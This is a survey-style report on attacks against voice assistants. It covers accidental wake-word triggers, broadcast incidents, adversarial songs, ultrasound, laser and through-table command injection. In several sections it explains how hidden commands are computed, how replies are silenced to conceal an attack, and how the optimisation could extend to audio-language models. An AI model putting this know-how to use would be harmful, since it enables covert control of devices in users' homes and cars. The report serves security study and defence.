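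The English audio consisted of thirteen 24-hour samples. Five came from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *House of Cards*, four from American evening news programmes, and four from collections of recorded speech that engineers use to train recognisers, including one of conversations at real dinner parties. The team played every sample twice, then replayed a ten-second excerpt around each suspected trigger ten times and kept only the excerpts that woke the speaker again. Two reviewers separately removed any case in which someone had said the wake word or a variant of it, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

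The hourly rates below are the counts divided by 312 hours, so they are biased upward in the same way as the Boston rates. The totals in the paper's text are slightly lower than its full count because they omit the dinner parties.

| English wake word | Accidental triggers | Per hour | Occurrences of the real wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 0.63 | 0 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 0.32 | 6 |
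| "Computer" | 80 | 0.26 | 43 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 0.21 | 67 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 0.14 | 9 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 0.07 | 0 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 0.03 | 2 |

The last column shows activations that a better detector could not prevent, because someone actually said the wake word. Newsreaders said "Amazon" 62 times, 49 of them about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. If the speaker woke every time, its total activation rate was about twice the rate for accidental triggers alone.

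The dinner parties are the closest thing in either study to ordinary conversation. In 24 hours they woke the seven English-language smart speakers 23 times altogether, compared with an average of about 43 times for a day of television series. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer spoken words at the dinner parties. The Google speaker did not follow this pattern. It woke seven times during one day of dinner parties and three times during five days of television. Counts this small could easily change with different guests.

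Speech caused nearly all the triggers. Six hours of recorded environmental noise produced none, but a ringing telephone in one series activated the speaker set to "Amazon", and a car horn in *The Simpsons* activated the one set to "Alexa". About half of all the accidental triggers also passed the manufacturers' second check on a server. Cortana's server was the exception, rejecting all but 8 of the 197 triggers in the main count. Cortana's high rate is therefore due more to a permissive first check than to a tendency to carry out unwanted requests.

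The number of accidental triggers also depended on the language. When the team played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and in a German dub, with each speaker set to the matching language, "Computer" had nine accidental triggers in English and one in German. The German phrase *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday") tends to wake "Amazon", and the Mandarin for "big brother" resembles "Echo". A carmaker that uses one wake word worldwide would have to test it in each language. Male and female readers caused about the same number of triggers.

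The two studies disagree on which products are the most reliable. Apple's HomePod had one of the highest rates in Boston, at 0.38 an hour, and the lowest English rate in the soundproof chamber, at 0.03. "Echo" was among the worst wake words in one study and better than "Alexa" in the other. The results differ partly because Schönherr and colleagues dropped triggers that never recurred in ten replays, while Dubois and colleagues kept them, and most of the triggers they recorded seldom recurred. The studies also used different programmes, software versions and some different hardware. Readers can therefore learn little about a product from a single published rate unless they also know the audio and the counting rule used.

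### Measuring how close a phrase is to the wake word

Playing television finds only the triggers that happen to be in the script. To search more systematically, Schönherr and colleagues used an edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one sequence into another. Theirs compares phones, the individual speech sounds, instead of letters:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{s\cdot S+d\cdot D+i\cdot I}{N}$$

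S is the number of phones to substitute, D the number to delete and I the number to insert. N is the number of phones in the wake word. The factors s, d and i weight each kind of change, and the program searches for the alignment of the two sequences with the lowest weighted total. The team fitted the factors to real triggers and got s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24.

"Commuter", one of the triggers that the team found for "Computer", makes a simple example. In the notation of the American pronouncing dictionary that the team used, the two words are:

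- Computer: K AH M P Y UW T ER
- Commuter: K AH M Y UW T ER

The wake word "computer" has eight phones, and "commuter" lacks only the P. That one deletion has a weight of 1.30, so the distance is 1.30 / 8 ≈ 0.16.

The phrase "a lesson" (AH L EH S AH N) triggered the wake word "Alexa" (AH L EH K S AH). Compared position by position, the last three phones differ, and three substitutions would give 3 × 1.46 / 6 = 0.73. Deleting the K, which lines up the S and the AH, and inserting an N at the end gives a lower total, so the distance is (1.30 + 0.24) / 6 ≈ 0.26.

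An extra sound counts less than a fifth as much as a missing one, because a detector can ignore an extra sound more easily than it can recognize a wake word with part of it missing. The full version of the method also weights each phone, so that swapping one vowel for another counts less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. The examples here use the average weight of 1 for every phone.

To test the measure, the team had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. For most wake words, the fully weighted distance worked clearly better than a plain count of changes. Of the 100 words it ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker, compared with 17 for the plain count. For "Alexa", the numbers were 24 and 9. For "Cortana", the weighted distance did slightly worse than the plain count.

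The method could also find phrases that people actually say. In the transcripts of the dinner parties, it found "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon", "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "all acts of" for "Alexa". All three woke the speaker when a synthetic voice read them.

Similarity of sound explains only some of the results, however. The 50,000 words produced 826 triggers, but the team excluded 571 of them before tuning because no choice of the three factors ranked them among the 500 words closest to the wake word. Some of these came from speakers with two wake words, where a trigger may resemble the other wake word, but that cannot account for most of them. Similarly, an Echo Dot tested in *LeakyPick* (2020) reliably reacted to 89 English words, 52 of which differed from "Alexa" by three or more changes in a simplified phonetic spelling. A manufacturer that tests only words resembling its wake word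 would miss many of the sounds that activate the assistant.

Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. In their word test, "Hey Cortana" had fewer triggers than "Cortana", but the shorter "Echo" had fewer still. How much a wake word differs from phrases that people commonly say matters more than its length.

### Generating confusable words

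Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *FakeWake*, generated "fuzzy words", which wake an assistant although they differ from its wake word, without using a dictionary of likely candidates. Their generator started from a known word such as "Alexa" and used a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants, tests them, keeps the most successful and varies those again. It had no access to the detector's program or scores, and the only information it needed was whether the device woke.

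TU Darmstadt, one of the two universities involved, reports in its summary, *Fake-Waking Voice Assistant*, that the search produced more than 960 fuzzy words in English and Chinese for eight popular assistants. Some differed considerably from the real wake word.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts words using yes-or-no questions about their sounds, which a person can follow. It showed that acceptance depended on a small part of the word, and if that part matched the wake word, the detector tolerated large differences elsewhere. Background noise, loudness and the speaker's sex had almost no effect.

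This last finding differs from that of the television study, in which voice and background mattered a great deal, because the two studies selected different sounds. A generator that keeps only successful words ends up with words that score well above the threshold, and a little noise does not push them below it. Television supplies mostly borderline cases, so a change in voice or background can determine whether the assistant activates.

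The proposed remedy is to add the fuzzy words to the training data as examples the detector must reject, so that the network learns to use the rest of the word as well. In the researchers' tests, retrained detectors resisted fuzzy words and also did better on the original data. Only the manufacturer can retrain a commercial product's detector, and a new search might find fuzzy words that activate it even after retraining.

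Two years later, commercial assistants still accepted generated words. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested words from a genetic algorithm, read in a standard male voice. The most effective word for each assistant woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time and Samsung's Bixby in 70% of attempts. Alexa was the easiest to wake overall. The successful words sounded so much like the real wake words that a human listener might have accepted them. Accepting them was a milder fault than the one in *FakeWake*, where some of the words were clearly different.

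No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the television experiments with current products, so the hourly rates from 2019 and 2020 cannot show how often today's assistants activate falsely. In September 2026, Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung still called false activations a persistent challenge. Their paper does not report how many hours the devices had listened, so its test data do not show how often false activations occur in use.

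### When the broadcast contains the real wake word

Retraining on confusable words would not have prevented the best-known incidents, because in each of them someone on television said the actual wake word.

The first case became public in January 2017. A six-year-old girl in Dallas had talked to her family's Echo about a dollhouse and cookies, and both arrived at the house. The San Diego television station CW6 reported the story, and its presenter Jim Patton said he loved the girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". Viewers then told the station that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses. Patton was describing a past order, so the assistants would have had to mistake "ordered" for "order" as well as a presenter for a user.

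The purchase in Dallas is well documented. Reports of the reactions in San Diego rest on what viewers told the station, and nobody published a count or device logs. No completed purchase caused by the broadcast has been confirmed, and Patton said he didn't think any of the orders had gone through. Amazon said at the time that users had to confirm a voice purchase by saying "yes". The evidence doesn't support later retellings in which the presenter bought dollhouses all over San Diego.

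Unlike CW6, Burger King set out to trigger viewers' Google Home speakers. In April 2017 the company released a 15-second advertisement in which an actor leaned towards the camera and said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The speakers answered by reading the start of Wikipedia's article on the burger, which someone had rewritten shortly beforehand in the style of an advertisement. Anyone could edit the article, so pranksters soon added false ingredients, including cyanide.

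Within about three hours of the launch, Google Home stopped reacting to the advertisement, although it still answered when a person asked the same question. Google had apparently blocked that particular recording by its audio fingerprint. Burger King then broadcast altered versions, which the block did not catch, and the speakers woke again. Journalists reproduced the effect on their own devices, so this incident is better established than the one in San Diego. No purchase was involved, but the incident showed that an advertiser could choose the words that a stranger's device would act on.

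In September 2017 an episode of the animated series *South Park* used the same trick as a joke. Its characters told Alexa and other assistants to do things such as set an alarm and add obscene items to a shopping list. Viewers posted messages and videos in which their own speakers obeyed. These posts are evidence that some devices reacted, but they do not show how many. Adding an item to a shopping list does not order it, so the episode is not evidence of unwanted purchases.

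### The Portland recording

In the San Diego case, a purchase supposedly required a spoken "yes". A similar safeguard failed in Portland, Oregon. In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that a Portland couple's Echo had recorded a conversation in their home and sent it to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned them and told them to unplug their devices. They did not believe him until he said they had been talking about hardwood floors.

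Amazon confirmed that the recording had gone out, and gave this account of how it happened:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke.
2. The assistant took the talk that followed for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud to whom it should send the message, and took part of the conversation for a name in the couple's contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that name was right, and took another part of the conversation for "right".

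According to Amazon, the Echo mistook the couple's continuing conversation for answers to its questions. Amazon had the logs and is the only source for this sequence of errors. It called the events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make them even less likely. The wife told KIRO 7 that she had not heard the device ask for permission. Both accounts could be true if the volume was low or the couple were talking over the device, but the public evidence does not settle the point.

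The first error made the later ones more likely. Once the assistant had woken and heard a request, it waited for a reply while two people kept talking, and it could take their speech as the answer. Repeated spoken confirmation therefore protects less against a false activation than it would if the errors were independent.

### The Apple and Google settlements

A false activation can cause harm even when no command follows, because the device may send the recording to a server. In the television study, almost every false activation the camera detected on Amazon and Google speakers also appeared in the companies' logs of recordings. In summer 2019, news reports revealed that people working for the manufacturers listened to some users' recordings to transcribe and label them. Several companies suspended the practice, and users in the United States sued Apple and Google.

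The plaintiffs who sued Apple alleged that Siri recorded private conversations after false activations and that Apple disclosed them to third parties. Some said they received advertisements for products they had only talked about, such as a brand of sports shoes. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement filed in federal court in California on 31 December 2024. Owners of Siri devices could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

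In a similar case, users alleged that Google Assistant had recorded them after mistaking other speech for its wake word, and that Google had used the recordings for targeted advertising. Google too denied wrongdoing, but agreed to pay $68 million in a settlement filed in January 2026.

Neither company admitted liability, and neither case reached a trial verdict. The television studies support the claim that assistants woke and sent recordings without a request from the user. The studies did not examine whether anyone used those recordings to choose advertisements, so that allegation remains unproven.

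## Audible sounds crafted to trigger an assistant

Everyone in the room could hear the Burger King advertisement's command to Google Home. An attacker would prefer a sound that the assistant acts on but people don't recognise as a command. Researchers have made such adversarial sounds since 2015, first as harsh noise and later by making small changes to ordinary songs.

### Why a recogniser and a listener can disagree

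Like a wake-word detector, a speech recogniser first reduces each short frame of sound to a few numbers, called features. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) notes that nearly all recognisers appear to use features from the same small family. Two sounds with almost the same features produce almost the same text, even if they differ in other ways. A person hears much of what the features leave out, so may find the two sounds quite different.

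*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that people typically need six or more frames to make out a speech sound, while most recognisers need only three or four. A recogniser can therefore transcribe speech that is too fast for a listener to follow.

Engineers also train a recogniser mostly on people talking and test it on similar recordings. Nothing in this process ensures that the recogniser will reject a hiss that happens to have the features of "open the door".

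### Searching for the right change

Most attacks start from a harmless recording and look for a small change that makes the recogniser output a chosen command:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)\qquad\text{with } |\delta_t|\le\varepsilon\text{ for every moment }t$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original recording, for example a song, as a long list of numbers.
- δ is the change that the attacker adds, with one value δ<sub>t</sub> for each number in the recording.
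- f is the recogniser, and f(x + δ) is its output for the altered recording.
- c is the command that the attacker wants as output.
- L is the loss, a number that shrinks as the output gets closer to c.
- ε is the largest change allowed at any moment. A smaller ε makes the change harder to hear, but also makes the command harder to produce.

The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* compares this with ordinary training. Training adjusts the model until it transcribes a given sound correctly, while an attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the sound. Both usually rely on gradient descent. In an attack, the software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number in δ would reduce the loss, moves each number a small step in that direction, and repeats. At 16,000 numbers per second, a two-second command gives the attacker 32,000 numbers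 to adjust, so the change to each can be very small.

The limit ε only approximates what people notice. A loud note can hide a quieter sound at a nearby pitch, but the same quiet sound would be noticeable during a pause. Some attacks therefore add a model of human hearing to the search.

An attacker needs the model's internal parameters to calculate those small steps. Security researchers call an attack that uses them "white-box". In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only submit sounds and observe the result, as is normally the case with a commercial assistant.

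### From mangled speech to altered songs

The earliest of these attacks was black-box and used trial and error instead of the formula. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reduced spoken commands to the features that recognisers commonly use and rebuilt a sound from those features alone. The result was noisy because the features do not contain enough information to restore the voice. The team kept the versions that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, accepted and people found hard to understand. Listeners transcribed the mangled "OK Google" as "cookie coo coo" or "Country coo coo", among other things. The phrase "cocaine noodles" was a natural confusion that other people had already noticed, not a product of this method.

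*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) repeated the attack with more background noise on an improved version of Google's recogniser. The researchers then tried a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. For this attack, they built a sound from scratch instead of starting from a spoken command. Sphinx recognised it as the right sequence of speech sounds, each as short as possible. When they placed it between two normally spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to write it down.

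Because a burst of noise may still attract attention, Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs. They altered each song until Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, assigned it the same sequence of speech sounds as the spoken command. Only four or five seconds of each 20-second clip carried the command.

Some of these songs also worked on a dictation app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, although the team had no access to its model. The app always transcribed "open the door" but never "airplane mode on". When the team broadcast a song over FM to a nearby radio, phones running the app displayed "open the door". This showed that radio could carry such a command, but the app only took dictation.

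Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial assistants in *Devil's Whisper* by building a rough imitation of each one. They sent about 1,500 clips to each company's public speech-to-text service and trained a small substitute model on the results. They then altered songs using both the substitute and Kaldi, expecting sounds that worked on two different models to be more likely to work on a third. Direct trial and error can take far more attempts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists one earlier method that used about 300,000 queries and succeeded less than 40% of the time.

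The table gives results for sounds played through a loudspeaker.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Tested on | Distance | Machine result | Listener result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | None | Google Now on a Samsung phone | 0.3 m | Every selected sound worked | At least half the transcriptions of "OK Google" were badly wrong |
| Carlini and colleagues, black-box | None | Google Now on a Samsung phone and an iPhone | About 3 m | 60% of plays, against 85% for normal speech | 41% understood, against 81% for normal speech |
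| Carlini and colleagues, white-box | Complete | CMU Sphinx | 0.5 m | 82 of 100 plays | 1 of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning |
| Yuan and colleagues | Complete | Kaldi, with an iPhone as microphone | 1.5 m | 60–96%, depending on command and loudspeaker | Nobody identified a word of the command |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Google Assistant, Google Home, Cortana, Amazon Echo | 5–15 cm | 46 of 80 plays | Nobody recognised over half the command at first hearing; 1.4% did at the second |

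The machine results are not directly comparable. Vaidya and colleagues chose their sounds from about a thousand candidates, so their perfect result on those sounds does not show how often the method works. Yuan and colleagues define success as the share of words the recogniser gets right. At 90%, a ten-word command has one wrong word on average, and if that word is "Echo", the speaker will not wake.

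*Devil's Whisper* is best known for its 98% success rate, which is the share of commands for which the team found at least one working sound. A sound counted as working if the device carried out the command at least twice within 30 plays. The 46 out of 80 in the table comes from a stricter comparison, in which the team played eight commands ten times each. "Okay Google, navigate to my home", which the team used to illustrate the danger to drivers, worked four times out of ten. The longest distance at which the team reported success was 2 metres, for a command telling an Echo to turn off the light.

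The same comparison shows that the altered songs worked better than songs with a quiet voice mixed in. When the team mixed a synthetic voice into the songs at a similar relative strength, the devices obeyed 9 times out of 80, all for the same command. When the voice was strong enough to match the altered songs' success rate, 43% of listeners recognised over half the command at first hearing.

A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker, because a song can contain the same command several times and a broadcast can reach many devices at once.

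### What loudspeakers and rooms do to the sound

An altered song that works as a digital file often fails when played aloud. The search tends to produce abrupt spikes in the signal that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce. Walls and furniture reflect the sound, so the microphone also receives many delayed, weaker copies. Background noise and the microphone's distortion alter the signal further. Any of these effects can be larger than the small change that carries the command.

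Researchers respond by including the effects in the search:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\operatorname{E}_{r,n}\Big[L\big(f(r*(x+\delta)+n),\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here r is the pattern of echoes that a particular room adds to a single click, and ∗ applies that pattern to the whole recording. The noise is n, and E is the average over many rooms and noises. The limit on δ still applies. The aim is now to find a change that works reasonably well under many conditions, even if it is not the best for any one of them.

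Carlini and colleagues made the search avoid spikes, then had the computer play each attempt, record it and correct the difference. Producing one command took 32 hours, and the result was suited to one loudspeaker. Yuan and colleagues instead added random noise during the search so that their songs would work with different equipment. This helped, but the same command still scored 96% on one loudspeaker and 60% on another.

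Making the songs more robust also made the changes easier to hear. Engineers express the strength of a change relative to the song as a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

P<sub>x</sub> is the average power of the song, P<sub>δ</sub> is the average power of the change, and the result is in decibels. For songs fed to Kaldi as files, the ratio was at least 14 decibels, so the change had at most 4% of the song's power. For songs played through air, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.7 decibels, so the change had roughly 70% of the song's power. Between 15% and 28% of listeners, depending on the type of music, noticed something abnormal in the songs fed as files, compared with 65% for the songs played through air.

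None of these experiments took place in a car. Road noise would make an attack harder, and so would echo cancellation if the song came from the car's own loudspeakers. But distances in a car are short, and cars of the same model have nearly the same cabin, loudspeakers and microphones, so an attacker might need to allow for far fewer kinds of echo than in people's homes.

### How much listeners really notice

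In most of these studies, paid online workers wrote down what they heard. They knew to listen for words, and some could replay the sound and earned a bonus for a correct answer. A driver who hears the sound once, while thinking about the traffic, would probably understand less.

Researchers are poor judges of whether people will understand the sounds they craft, because they already know the hidden command. Carlini and colleagues thought their mangled version of "call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners understood it 94% of the time, more often than they understood the original recording. The demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* warns that its sounds become easier to understand once the reader knows the hidden command. A video that shows the command on screen while playing the sound is therefore a bad test of whether people would notice it.

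Transcription can also underestimate what people hear. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that much of what people perceive is hard for them to report, so a listener who cannot write down a command may still have heard more than meaningless noise. They examine this problem in five experiments with adversarial speech.

Still, listeners can notice something odd without recognizing it as a command. Two-thirds of the listeners to the *Devil's Whisper* songs heard noise, but only 16% thought someone was talking. In Yuan and colleagues' survey, 40% blamed the noise on the loudspeaker or thought it resembled radio noise. A driver who hears noise in a song would have little reason to connect it with the voice assistant.

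### Music that stops the assistant from waking

The same kind of search can cause missed activations. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) composed guitar-like music that prevents an Echo from detecting "Alexa". The search maximizes the detector's errors on the real wake word instead of bringing the output closer to a chosen command.

Li and colleagues had no access to Amazon's detector, but Amazon's researchers had published its general design. The team built and trained an imitation, adjusted the pitch and loudness of the notes until the imitation failed, and then played the music to a real Echo. They simulated the echoes of different rooms while adjusting the notes, and the music lost its effect without this step.

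When the music played 1.4 metres from the Echo, about as loud as the person speaking, the Echo missed all 90 wake words spoken from different distances and angles. When the music played from 2.3 metres away at 40 decibels, far quieter than the voice, the Echo still missed 51 of 90. Ordinary guitar music at the higher volume and the longer distance caused only one miss in 90. Music that started a second after the wake word had no effect.

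The paper summarises its results with the F1 score, which combines the share of wake words detected with the share of detections that are genuine. The score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. If only 11% of detections were genuine, there must have been about 80 false activations alongside the 10 correct ones, yet the paper describes false activations as relatively uncommon. The counts of missed wake words are more reliable evidence.

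Li and colleagues chose the wake-word detector partly because Amazon updates it less often than the recogniser on its servers. They mention distracted driving as a possible danger. A driver who gets no response may repeat the wake word or look at the screen, and would probably blame road noise rather than the music.

### A speaker that obeys its own loudspeaker

Most attacks need a loudspeaker near the assistant, and a smart speaker has one built in. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made Amazon Echo devices play recordings of spoken commands, which the devices picked up through their own microphones and carried out. The recordings could come over Bluetooth from a phone the attacker had previously paired with the Echo, or from an internet radio station the user had been persuaded to open.

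Echo cancellation evidently left enough of the command for the Echo to recognise. An Echo also normally turns down its playback after detecting the wake word, which makes the rest of the command quieter. The team found a flaw that kept the volume up and, on average, doubled the rate at which the Echo recognised its own commands. Another flaw let a malicious voice app stay open for more than an hour instead of the usual eight seconds. Such an app could answer in Alexa's place and ask the user for a PIN.

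These flaws let the team get commands carried out correctly 99% of the time. It used them to control household appliances, buy items and change calendar entries. In trials in three homes, the attack kept working unnoticed in most cases. Amazon rated the reported vulnerabilities as medium severity.

The commands in this attack were ordinary synthetic speech, so anyone nearby could understand them. The attack works only if nobody is within earshot or nobody reacts in time, which is more likely in an empty home than in an occupied car. However, cars routinely play radio and Bluetooth audio through their loudspeakers, so carmakers need to test whether their echo cancellation removes enough of a spoken command to keep the assistant from responding.

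### What happened when researchers tried the attacks again

Altered songs and other computed sounds have done poorly in later tests. In July 2019, Chen and colleagues played songs made with the *CommanderSong* method to four commercial assistants. None of the 80 plays led to the intended action, although some songs woke Google's assistant. Li and colleagues tried several earlier attacks on Alexa and Siri, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly.

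The *Devil's Whisper* sounds worked on Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. The team suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music in the background, because seven of eight songs with a plainly audible synthetic voice also failed. Three years later, Esposito and colleagues tested on the Echo the best tools then available for making hidden commands. Some of the sounds worked, but so rarely that the team used ordinary synthetic speech instead.

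An update can stop an existing sound from working, but an attacker may be able to compute a new one for the updated model, so these failures do not mean that manufacturers have solved the problem. The protection also depends on frequent updates. A recogniser on a server may change without the owner noticing, but one installed in a car may stay the same until the next remote software update, which gives an attacker more time to use a working sound.

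The published tests also predate the spread of audio-language models, which take in sound directly and can produce a reply or an action without a separate speech recogniser. The optimisation applies to them in principle, with f as the whole model and c as the desired reply or action. An attacker might have more freedom, because many wordings could lead to the same action. But the results for Kaldi or a 2019 Echo cannot show how often such an attack would succeed on a current model. If the model keeps no transcript, investigators would also find it harder to work out why a car had acted.

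## Commands sent by ultrasound and laser light

People cannot hear commands sent by ultrasound or laser light, whereas most listeners noticed noise in the altered songs, even when they could not make out a command. Ultrasound lies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing, and a laser beam makes no sound. Both can make a microphone produce the electrical signal of a spoken command, which the wake-word detector and the recogniser then process like any other speech.

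### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A recogniser does not need ultrasound, so devices contain a filter that removes it. However, the filter comes after the microphone and its amplifier, which may already have turned some of the ultrasound into a signal in the speech range.

The output of an ideal microphone would rise and fall in exact proportion to the sound. Real microphones and amplifiers deviate slightly from this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the deviation with a squared term:

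$$y=a_1 s+a_2 s^2$$

Here, s is the arriving sound, y is the electrical output, and a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are constants that depend on the hardware. The squared term slightly distorts ordinary speech, but with ultrasound it creates new, lower frequencies.

Suppose two loudspeakers play steady tones of 25 kHz and 26 kHz, which nobody can hear. Squaring their sum gives the square of each tone plus twice their product. The squares contain only a constant and tones at 50 and 52 kHz. The product is more interesting:

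$$2\cos(2\pi\cdot 25000\,t)\cos(2\pi\cdot 26000\,t)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 1000\,t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot 51000\,t)$$

The filter removes everything above the audible range, including the two original tones, and leaves the 1 kHz tone, which is in the middle of the speech band. The recording therefore contains an audible tone that neither loudspeaker played.

To send speech, an attacker makes the strength of a single ultrasonic tone, the carrier, follow a voice signal m(t). If the carrier has frequency f<sub>c</sub>, the sound is

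$$s(t)=\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Because cos²x equals (1 + cos 2x)/2, the square of this sound is

$$s^2(t)=\tfrac12+m(t)+\tfrac12 m^2(t)+\tfrac12\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The last term lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it along with the ultrasound in a<sub>1</sub>s. The constant ½ carries no sound. The recogniser receives a<sub>2</sub>(m + m²/2), the original voice signal with some distortion. The distortion is small if m stays well below 1.

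The squared term also shortens the range of these attacks. Halving the strength of the ultrasound at the microphone reduces the recovered voice to a quarter of its strength, so it fades with distance faster than ordinary speech does. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech. Turning up the transmitter helps only to a point, because its loudspeaker distorts sound in the same way as the microphone and at high power begins to play the hidden command out loud (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, *Light Commands*, 2020).

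### Ultrasound through the air

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 16 types of device, including phones, smart speakers, computers and a car. They tested separately whether ultrasound could wake the assistant and whether it could deliver a command after someone had started the recogniser by hand. At least one of the two worked on every device, but the maximum range was between 2 cm for an iPhone 6 Plus and 175 cm for an iPhone 4s. An Amazon Echo accepted "open the back door" from 165 cm. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the microphones and amplifiers, because several of the iPhones ran the same assistant.

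These distances come from laboratory tests with moderate background noise and the microphone directly facing a powerful transmitter. A portable version with a phone as the transmitter worked on an Apple Watch from 2 cm away, and from 27 cm with an amplifier. That might be enough to attack a device while walking past it, but only in a crowd.

The car was an Audi Q3. Its recogniser correctly identified a Chinese navigation command sent by ultrasound from up to 10 cm away. The researchers had switched the recogniser on by hand, and the paper reports no test on the road. The experiment shows that the microphone in a production car can turn ultrasound into a command. It provides little evidence about an attack from outside, since anyone who can hold a loudspeaker 10 cm from the microphone is already in the car and could enter a false destination on the screen. A small transmitter hidden near the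 microphone would be a more realistic threat, but the recogniser would still have to be activated by the wake word or the button, unless the car's wake-free mode covers the command.

Other researchers extended the range. *POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands* reports high success rates against an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, considered a more ambitious attack, in which someone on the road tells an Echo inside a house to open the garage door. They divided the voice signal into narrow frequency bands and played these through an array of 61 loudspeakers, so that each one leaked less of the audible command. This raised the range to about 7.6 metres in open space. Sugawara and colleagues note that the remaining audible leakage still limited the range, and that a window would reduce the range further.

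### Ultrasound through a table

Sound also travels through solids, often with less loss than through air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small transmitter to the underside of a table and sent commands to a phone lying on top. The vibration was too slight to feel, and it reached the phone whichever way the phone was turned.

To check that the command came through the table, the team blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. Ultrasound sent through the air then no longer worked, but the attack through the table still did.

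With the phone 30 cm from the transmitter, the attack succeeded on 15 of 17 phone models, 11 with Google Assistant and four with Siri. The two exceptions, from Huawei and Samsung, both had curved backs. To test whether software explained the difference, Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Samsung phone and on a Xiaomi phone that the attack had worked on. The attack still worked only on the Xiaomi, so the body of the Samsung phone was probably the cause. Metal, glass and fibreboard tables all carried the commands well, but a fourth type did not. On metal, the attack worked at about 9 metres, the length of the longest table the team could get.

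Most assistants reply aloud, which could reveal the attack. So Yan and colleagues first ordered the phone to turn down its volume, and hid a microphone under the table to pick up the replies. In a quiet laboratory, background noise masked the replies from about half a metre away. The team could hold a conversation with the phone, have it read out a security code from a text message, and place a call in its owner's name. Five volunteers who weren't looking at their screens didn't notice anything.

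None of these experiments tested a phone in a car. A phone on the centre console might be a similar target, but the results for metal and glass do not show whether the soft plastic or rubber that consoles are mostly made of would carry the signal.

### Ordinary loudspeakers

The attacks described so far all need a special transmitter close to the victim. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, showed that a phone or computer loudspeaker can be enough. These loudspeakers can play sounds somewhat above 16 kHz, which most adults hear poorly or not at all. An attacker can hide a command at these frequencies in a video, web page or app, and the victim's own equipment plays it.

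Children may hear a command that is "inaudible" to adults. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can still hear them. A child in the back seat might notice a sound that the driver doesn't.

Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices in two arrangements. In one, a device's loudspeaker played the command to its own microphone, much as the Echo had done with ordinary synthetic speech. This worked on 10 of the 17. Assistants mute or lower their loudspeaker as soon as they detect the wake word. In 100 trials with each device, the shortest delay before this happened was 0.77 seconds, so the whole command had to fit into that time. "Open the door" and "turn on airplane mode" both did when the synthetic voice spoke fast enough.

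In the other arrangement, one device played the command to another, and the time limit no longer applied. This worked on 16 of the 17 devices. In one demonstration, a web page open on a desktop computer played the command to a phone, which then unlocked a smart lock. The standard distance was 25 cm, and the longest listed in the paper was 4.6 metres.

Silencing the assistant's reply was harder than delivering the command. When a device's own speaker plays the command, turning down the volume to hide the reply usually turns down the command too. Only the three iPhones that responded were an exception, because they have a separate volume setting for Siri's voice. When the command came from a second device, the team could silence the reply on 15 of the 16 devices.

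Only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted both arrangements, and it had also been the hardest device for Zhang and colleagues to attack. Xia and colleagues measured its microphone's output as the sound level rose, and it stayed proportional to the input up to about 115 decibels. On an iPhone X, distortion began at 73 decibels. The squared term in the formula was too weak on the older phone to use at normal volume.

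But the older phone also picked up quiet speech poorly. When another phone played "Hey Siri" softly from 50 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke in only 10% of attempts, compared with 100% for the iPhone X. A carmaker would therefore have to be careful about choosing a less sensitive microphone for protection, because the microphone has to pick up the driver's voice over road noise.

This weakness also lasts longer than the one behind the altered songs because it comes from the microphone hardware. A software update can add a filter to detect traces of ultrasound in the recording, but it cannot change how the microphone distorts sound.

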